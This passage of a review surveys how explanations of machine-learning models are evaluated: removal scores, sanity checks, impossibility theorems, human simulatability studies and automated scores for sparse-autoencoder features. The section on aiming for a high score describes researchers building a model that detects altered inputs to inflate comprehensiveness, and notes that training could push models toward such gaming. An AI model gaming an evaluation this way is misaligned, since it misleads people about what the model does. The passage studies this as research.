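ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. ROAR also scores a saliency method as a whole and can't assess a single explanation. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests retrained networks, while the maps explain the original one. In the farm example, a network retrained on pictures without grass could learn to recognise the cows themselves. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and the faithful map of the grass would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous,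 because the same information may be present elsewhere in the input. They argue that a fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original model.

Another solution, which takes less computation than retraining, is to fill the gaps more naturally. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, adds a little noise and skips the retraining. Its rankings of eight saliency methods had a correlation of 0.84 with the rankings after retraining when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. However, ROAD adds an assumption about what should replace the missing pixels, and filling a gap from its surroundings can restore some of the information that the test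 was supposed to remove.

Agreement between ROAD and retraining doesn't show that either is right, because they may share an error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurrier maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a saliency method could score better by blurring its maps without becoming more faithful.

The third approach prepares the model for missing features by adding randomly masked copies of its examples to the training data. Hsia and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by Hase and colleagues. This approach tests the same model that makes the predictions, but it requires control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it. Training on masked examples may also change which features the model uses.

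A related method, EVAL-X, leaves the original model alone and trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs. The evaluator then predicts the answer from the cited words. This tests whether those words support the answer, not whether the original model used them. EVAL-X was meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by citing a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the answer that achieved optimal scores.

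### When two criteria disagree

Even with a perfect way to remove features, the scores could still conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove this by constructing a small model with four input features. The table shows three explanations of the same output, with the model's score rescaled to equal 1 when all four features are present.

| Two top features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
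|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

The explanation that cites features 2 and 3 scores better on sufficiency than the one that cites 3 and 4, but worse on comprehensiveness. The explanation that cites 1 and 2 has a perfect infidelity score, because its numbers exactly match the change in the model's output when each feature is removed alone, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. These results differ because removing one feature, removing two and keeping two affect the model differently, not because of measurement error.

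Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement until an evaluator decides what people should learn about the model from the explanation, which altered inputs are relevant and how to combine the results. They argue that these decisions should depend on what the explanation is for.

Their main example comes from American credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, which divides joint effects among the features involved, assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the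 short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Dividing a joint effect among the factors that produce it is reasonable for allocating responsibility, but less so for helping applicants find errors. The law is partly meant to help applicants correct errors, but it has no rule for ranking factors that act together, so Shanklin and colleagues leave the ranking open. Their approach makes the choice of ranking explicit but doesn't always resolve it.

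### What happens when someone aims for a high score

Someone can deliberately raise a removal score by changing either the model or the explanation. Hsia and colleagues changed the model, using the detection routine described earlier. For a task with two possible answers, they trained a separate network to distinguish five kinds of text: an ordinary review, the cited words for either answer, and the leftover words for either answer. Ordinary reviews went to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. The routine set the confidence in the original answer to 1 for cited words alone and to 0 for leftover words.

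On film reviews, this reduced average confidence for the leftover words from 77.7% to 1.6%. Even randomly chosen words then scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, up from 0.01. That was higher than any real explanation method had scored before the manipulation, when LIME was best at 0.38.

The experiment shows that good behaviour on real inputs does little to limit what a model does with altered ones. It doesn't show that existing scores are inflated, because no ordinary model contains such a routine. However, training that rewards comprehensiveness could push a model towards a similar one, even if nobody intends to cheat.

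Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, kept the model fixed and searched for the explanation with the highest score. The score was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every number of removed or restored words. The search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On sentences from film reviews, it scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of five standard methods. It was also slightly faster than LIME.

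Zhou and Shah argue that if the score measures quality, there is little reason to use a method that scores lower. They also checked whether the search had merely exploited the formula by testing its result on four other measures. It was again the best on the share of words that must be removed before the model changes its answer, at 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME, and it was competitive on two others. On the fourth, a random ranking beat every real method, which they attribute to a flaw in the measure.

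These results suggest that optimising the explanation is less dangerous than optimising the model, at least for the one classifier and dataset in the study. But comparisons between methods can be circular. Occlusion, a popular method, rates each word by how much the output changes when that word is deleted. One popular score checks whether a word's rating matches that same change. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 on this score by definition, so the result isn't evidence about whether deleting single words is a good way to understand the model.

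### Checking the methods and the scores

Other tests of explanation methods don't depend on a removal score. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps before and after replacing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random values. They replaced the weights either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network. A method that explains what the model has learned should produce a different map once that learning is gone. In a second test, they compared maps from a normal model with maps from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed.

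Later work complicated this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do produce different maps when the model's weights are randomised. Guided Backprop modifies the gradients. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In a picture with a single object, any method that picks out visible structure may highlight much the same pixels before and after randomisation. Failing the test is therefore a warning about a method, though a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

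In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores themselves are reliable, using methods psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They used each score to rank the saliency methods separately on each picture. A reliable score should produce similar rankings on different pictures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Across 10,000 small photographs, the highest alpha for any version of the scores was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector they had included as a control.

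Small choices in how the test was run also changed which method ranked first. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came first on AOPC, but when they used random colours, SHAP did. Removing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the rankings. Edge detection, which ignores the model, was then among the best methods, because it rates flat areas of colour as unimportant and replacing those areas destroys little information.

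The study used only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as a demonstration that scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. It still matters for anyone who relies on single explanations, because an average over thousands of pictures can be precise even when it poorly predicts which method will work best on the next picture. Comparisons between datasets also need care. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets and concluded that the properties of the data seemed to be the main influence on the scores.

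A consistent score can still be wrong, and checking it requires ground truth. Zhou and Shah created ground truth by giving film reviews random labels and planting words or sentences that revealed the label, so that a model could succeed only by using them. When they inserted a single obvious word such as "terrible" or "excellent", their search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When they inserted a whole sentence into only the positive reviews, the search recovered 92% of its words and LIME recovered 84%.

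The search did less well when the clue was a choice between common words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. In that case it recovered 60% of the relevant words, compared with 65% for SHAP. Deleting "a" doesn't turn it into "the", so a removal score doesn't measure the effect of the change that would reverse the answer. The explanation with the highest removal score therefore didn't always best identify what the model used.

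Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead used data with no pattern to learn. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. The models performed at about chance level, as they should. Over many sequences, an unbiased attribution method should pick each position and each word or punctuation mark as the most important about equally often.

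Instead, the methods clearly favoured some positions and symbols over others. Vanilla Gradients usually had the strongest position bias. On sequences of full stops and commas, its distance from an even spread over positions was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME's distances were 0.23 and 0.07. ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular symbols. Some of this bias may come from the models, since even a model that has learned nothing useful can respond more to some positions than others. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so they must also have introduced bias.

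Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem. For sequences of unique punctuation marks, both were close to 0 for all six methods, including Vanilla Gradients. A sufficiency of 0 normally indicates an excellent explanation, but here it meant only that the model's confidence hardly changed whatever the researchers removed. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating such values as a sign that the model has learned nothing from the data.

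They also tested a real task, recognising statements about cause and effect, on which both models were almost perfect. Each input contained three sentences, and every set of three appeared in all six possible orders, so the explanations should not have favoured any position overall. The biases were smaller than in the artificial task, but BERT's explanations were still biased towards the last sentence. Strong evidence in the text seems to reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

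Planted features provide the clearest ground truth for attributions, but researchers can plant only the mechanisms they think of. A method that finds an inserted word may still fail on a model that combines dozens of weak clues.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some failures are mathematical and would remain even with better tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a person who has an attribution for one input and wants to know how the model would respond if a feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances or whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

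Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline may be the training data or a single reference input, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the same attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

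The theorem has two further conditions. The possible models must be flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The baseline must also include values outside the small range of changes that the person is asking about. Under these conditions, any rule for answering the question from the attribution alone satisfies:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

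Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both are worst-case values over all possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, for a sum of 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is credit score, and it gives a 0.7 probability of getting a loan at a score of 600 and 0.4 at the baseline of 500. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.3. In one such model, the probability rises steadily, so a slightly higher score would help. In another, it peaks at 590 and is already falling at 600, so a higher score would hurt. Both models get the same attribution because it depends only on the values at 500 and 600. The general proof similarly uses the fact that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value,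 there is a model that has both.

The theorem shows that people can't rely on the common inference that a positive SHAP number means increasing the feature would raise the output, or that a zero means the feature doesn't matter. The numbers still correctly divide the difference from the baseline according to SHAP's own rules. The theorem also doesn't rule out that these inferences succeed on the models people train, which may be more regular than the worst case.

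Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost all the tasks. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the input, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method was clearly better than guessing on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whether a map can identify a larger region.

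*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as income and bank balance. A stable ranking would stay the same for both models, so it would be wrong about one of them.

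Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. For any model with a gradient, the gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping attribution and running the model on many altered inputs chosen for the question.

Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change faster than its input. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs of the model would be enough to detect whether changing those pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works for testing a specific suspicion about a few features but not for searching a whole picture.

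## Do higher-scoring explanations help people predict and correct a model?

Removal scores compare an explanation with the model without involving a reader, so an explanation can score well even if no one learns from it. Researchers test what people learn by asking them to predict the model's outputs, change those outputs, or catch the model's mistakes.

### How a simulatability experiment works

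In the basic design, people study some inputs together with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new inputs. The aim is to match the model, including its mistakes, and not to give the right answer. People can learn a good deal from plain examples, so the researchers also need a baseline, which is people's accuracy after studying the same examples without explanations. The simplest measure of an explanation's benefit is the difference:

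gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this measure and added controls that earlier experiments had lacked. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown the explanation beside a test input can see the model's answer. To prevent this, their main test explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also chose test inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, because people who give the right answer will match an accurate model most of the time. Participants had to predict every output, because letting them skip some would make a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs look better than it is.

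The study used two kinds of test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The alteration changed the model's output about half the time, so knowing the original output didn't help.

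Everyone made the predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this problem by using different people for each condition. They also added a placebo, a heat map based on the picture alone, in case any map at all makes people pay closer attention. They report a ratio instead of a difference:

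utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without explanations and 69% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points and the utility is 1.15.

### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

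Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to a few features. Anchor gave a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer whenever it applies. The prototype method showed a similar known case and the features that made it similar. The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the answer. The fifth, a composite, combined the other four. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with the same data grouped first by dataset and then by type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

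| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3* | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The two clear gains are for LIME on incomes (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points) and for prototypes in the counterfactual test (roughly 1 to 18 points), and both estimates are imprecise. The table also contains 20 comparisons, so on average one would reach significance by chance if no method worked. But the intervals are also too wide to conclude that the other methods are useless. For example, the interval for the composite's effect on film reviews runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

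One film review shows how a correct explanation can fail to help people predict a model's answer. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but rated it as negative after three words were replaced, including "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor had given the presence of "bittersweet" as its rule for the positive rating. Without that word, the rule no longer applied, so people couldn't use it to predict the new rating. After seeing various kinds of explanations, people answered correctly in only 7 of 13 responses. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish features that are sufficient for an answer from those that are necessary.

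### Changing a model's answer without being able to predict it

Predicting a model's output requires weighing everything in the input, which may be too hard after seeing only a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an easier task. Its 173 online participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time. Participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, without changing the experience the review described. The model's confidence updated as they typed, and they tried about 7.5 edits per review.

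Explanations appeared only in the training rounds. A test round without explanations followed every two training rounds, because Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned. These are the results for a classifier based on BERT:

| Explanation in training | Model's answers guessed correctly | Answers reversed by editing in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) |
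|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, but people who had seen the cue words reversed the model's answer about two and a half times as often as those who had seen no explanation. Arora and colleagues estimated the difference at 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6) after adjusting for which test reviews people received. The evidence for the word weights alone was weaker. People reversed 23.6% of answers while Integrated Gradients was on the screen, compared with 15.0% without it, but this benefit disappeared in the test.

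The cue words came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate the BERT classifier. It agreed with the classifier on 88.2% of the reviews they had collected for this purpose. The list contained the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer across all reviews, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients explained one review at a time. This may be why the list was easier to apply to a new review. Swapping words from a list takes only modest knowledge of the classifier, since people can do it without knowing how the classifier combines the words, but an experiment that measured only prediction would have missed that knowledge.

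### Do match and removal scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map on three tasks. They recruited 1,150 people online, and the main analyses cover 723 who passed the screening. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. Participants could look back at the first five pictures while predicting.

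In one task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass). In another, the classifier separated leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges. In the third, the classifier often confused two species of fox. The table shows the utility scores, and an asterisk again marks results significantly better than no explanation.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
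|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

People's average accuracy on the husky task rose from about 62% to 82% with Grad-CAM, which is good evidence that people can learn about a shortcut from a saliency map. The condition people were in accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on the husky task and 4% on the leaves task, and had no significant effect on the fox task.

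Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because the maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, as in the apple example. To test this, they used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that the maps highlighted for the two classes in each task. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the maps were. Knowing where to look was enough on the husky task because snow and grass look very different.

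They also checked whether a deletion score, one of the removal scores, predicted usefulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where maps helped people, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Six methods per task are too few to establish that faithful maps are worse for people, but the results don't support using a deletion score to choose a map for them.

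*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides the main evidence on match scores. Its 320 lay participants judged whether an image classifier's label was right, which is closer to how people use such systems than predicting the output. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others also saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label, or a map from a separate network that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier.

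Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the pictures to fool the classifier. On ImageNet pictures, people were right 72.4% of the time with no visual explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 76.1% with similar pictures. With the map that ignored the classifier, they were right 72.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the results with the real saliency maps. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time with no visual explanation, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation.

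Results improved when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected labels based on the classifier's confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and adding a heat map raised this to as much as 88.8%. But people shown the maps that didn't depend on the classifier also did better than the automatic rule, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object.

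Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each picture with the map's match scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures may understate the relationship. For some pictures, as few as two people saw a given map, so the accuracy for a single picture is noisy, and noise lowers correlations. The comparison also covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether match scores identify the maps that help people catch mistakes. Still, a correlation near zero is poor support for treating the explanation method with the highest overlap as the most helpful.

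### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Hase and Bansal also tried an easier measure, asking students to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both datasets, but the composite had no clear effect on prediction. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on incomes. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings may reflect some of what people learned, but the study didn't show that they do.

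*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nevertheless treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness as established, and so uses a second trained model instead of human readers to estimate usefulness. Hase and Bansal's results don't rule out such a correlation, but they are a reason to check it for each kind of explanation.

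People can even prefer the system that helps them less. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. Schuff and colleagues point out that an explanation people dislike is also a problem, because nobody will use it.

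A likeable explanation can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw explanations tended to accept the classifier's labels more often, except in the group whose heat maps did not depend on the classifier. On the altered dog pictures, where every label was wrong, explanations tended to make people agree with the mistakes, and people did best when they saw only the confidence figure. The heat maps usually covered a broad region of the dog, which may look like support for any breed. Accepting more labels raises accuracy when the model is usually right, so over-reliance could look like understanding in a study of an accurate model.

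*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of part-based explanations for a bird classifier, measures how often participants chose the model's answer and how often they chose the true species. It helps to record these separately because someone can identify a bird correctly without foreseeing that the model will get it wrong. The study also measures confidence. With the paper's proposed explanation method, confidence on a four-option scale averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, so participants had some sense of when they were wrong.

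Automatic scores predict people's ratings poorly as well. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and cite the sentences that support the answer. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by a score that combines the correctness of the answer with the match between the cited sentences and those that annotators chose. The match is an F1 score:

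F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of cited sentences that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant sentences that the system cites. One question asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. Two sentences were relevant, one placing the town in the Kalahari and the other giving the desert's area. A system answered correctly but cited the sentence about the town's location and an irrelevant one about its size. Its precision and recall were both 0.5, so its F1 was also 0.5. Citing the sentence with the area instead of the one with the location would have given the same score, but it would also have let a reader check the figure.

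Seventy-five crowdworkers each rated 25 answers from one of 15 systems. Ten systems came from the leaderboard, and five were artificial extremes, such as correct answers with random sentences. The workers judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system reached it. Most rank correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues report similar results from other research. In a study of written explanations for answers about pictures, the best of ten automatic scores correlated at only 0.29 with human ratings.

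The correlation between the leaderboard score and human ratings also weakened over time. Among systems submitted within the same 12 months, it fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, since developers were competing on that score. Each period contained only a few of the ten real systems, so the trend is at most suggestive. The study also measured perceived quality rather than what people learned.

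### PASTA, a score trained on human ratings

If existing scores don't match human ratings, researchers can train a score that does. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people and used them to build a score called PASTA. The ratings cover 20 explanation methods: 14 that produce saliency maps and six that list concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Annotators answered six questions, including whether the explanation was easy to understand, whether they could trust it, and how much it changed when the picture changed.

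To score a new explanation, an existing vision-language model turns the heat map or the list of concepts into a set of numbers, and a small network predicts the human rating from them. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on pictures and explanation methods that it had not seen in training. Its best rank correlation with the annotators' most common rating was 0.50, on whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the answer. For ease of understanding, it was 0.25. The corresponding figures for a single human annotator were 0.84 and 0.72. (If the most common rating includes that annotator's own vote, the human figures are somewhat flattering.)

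In the preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared PASTA's ranking of three methods with the ranking from an earlier benchmark based on human expectations, and described the two as consistent. Guided Backprop came last in both rankings, but the order of the top two methods differed, and their PASTA scores were almost equal.

None of the six questions tests whether annotators could predict the model. All the proposed uses rely on the version of PASTA trained on the consistency question. That question is close to a definition of plausibility, so the false map of the cow in the farm example would probably get a high rating.

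Kazmierczak and colleagues propose three uses:

- **Choosing an explanation.** For each picture, PASTA picks the explanation with the highest predicted rating from several methods. The average faithfulness correlation of the chosen explanations was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods, so choosing by predicted preference did not reduce faithfulness here. Both values are low.
- **Comparing models.** They compared four sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For saliency methods that use the network's internal activity, such as Grad-CAM, the predicted ratings fell as the model grew. Methods that alter the input showed no such fall. The researchers suspect that larger networks produce stray patches in the maps, in which case the ratings reflect how well the explanation method suits the network more than how understandable the network is.
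- **Changing an explanation method.** RISE is a saliency method that tries random masks on a picture and favours those that keep the model's confidence high. The researchers added the predicted rating to its criterion.

The new criterion for RISE is:

value of a mask = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × model's confidence

Setting λ to 0 gives the original method, and at λ = 1 only the predicted rating counts. In one example, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the faithfulness correlation from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to highlight areas without justification and to leave out others. In a second example, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. We can't tell from two examples how common the problem is, but Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising only for preference neglects the model's true behaviour.

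They also suggest using PASTA in training in future work, so that networks learn to produce explanations people like. This would be riskier than using PASTA to choose among finished explanations. Like Baniecki and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, a network trained on PASTA could learn to produce pleasing maps without becoming easier to understand.

It is safer to combine human ratings with other measures. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a filter that withholds a model's prediction when its explanation is likely to be poor. The filter uses the explanation, its estimated faithfulness and its stability. When the model predicted whether breast cancer patients need surgery, the filter separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUC of 0.67, against 0.60 for an adapted version of PASTA. On income data, the figures were 0.94 and 0.58.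 In these tests, the researchers simulated the human judgements and counted an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. The filter received measurements of faithfulness and stability, so part of its advantage came from how the tests defined a good explanation.

### The case for automatic scores

Human studies can be expensive and hard to repeat, which is an argument for automatic scores. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on theirs, with sessions of 90 minutes. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that such studies are often infeasible in medicine because the participants need training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes human studies as difficult to scale, which is one reason researchers now use language models in place of readers. But cost isn't always a good reason to avoid human studies, since Colin and colleagues' participants needed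 only five to eight minutes, and testing one method on one task cost about $50.

Noise and dependence on the task are harder to avoid in human studies. Hase and Bansal's estimates had margins of about 8 to 13 points on either side, so their study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Similar training pictures were the best explanation on ImageNet but significantly reduced accuracy on the full set of dog pictures. Vanilla Gradients was among the worst methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves. Choosing a method from a single human study might therefore work no better on a new task than choosing one by its deletion score.

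A null result may also come from the interface or people's limits rather than the explanation. Prototypes helped students in Hase and Bansal's study when the explanation was beside the input, but not when they had to remember it. Schuff and colleagues found that word length distorts how people interpret highlighted text.

Even a correct explanation may not help people predict a model, so a failure to help is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. In one part of their study, Arora and colleagues used a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a review, and highlighted the words according to those weights. Participants who saw the highlights correctly guessed 54.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 53.1% for those without explanations. They also describe a study of house-price models in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not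 one with eight.

This defence works when a score is meant only to measure faithfulness, but not when a paper presents a high score as evidence that people will understand the model. The studies by Colin and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues found little connection between the scores and what people could do.

This weak connection could mean either that faithfulness matters little to what people learn or that the scores measure it badly. More recent experiments make it possible to separate these two possibilities. Baer and colleagues found that people predicted worse from highlights that were only 70% correct, which suggests that faithfulness matters and that poor scores are partly responsible for the weak connection, although their study used graphs, not photographs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a before-and-after design like Hase and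 Bansal's to explanations that language models write about themselves. A more direct test would be to plant a known feature in a model, calculate the automatic scores for several explanations of the model, and have people predict its outputs from the same explanations.

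## Do scores for descriptions of neurons and features detect real structure?

Descriptions of neurons and features explain a model's internal parts, but a model can have far too many parts for people to check every description. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 features for a fairly small language model. Researchers therefore use language models both to write the descriptions and to replace the reader in a simulatability test. The resulting automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its description.

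A high score shows that the description works on the test passages, but researchers often treat it as evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. One proposed reason is superposition: a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by approximating the network's activity as a sum:

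x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activity at one point in a text, d₁ to dₘ are the directions of the features, and z₁ to zₘ are their strengths, most of which are zero. The autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the strengths from x, and a decoder, which stores the directions. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping few features active. This objective includes nothing about concepts or how the network uses them.

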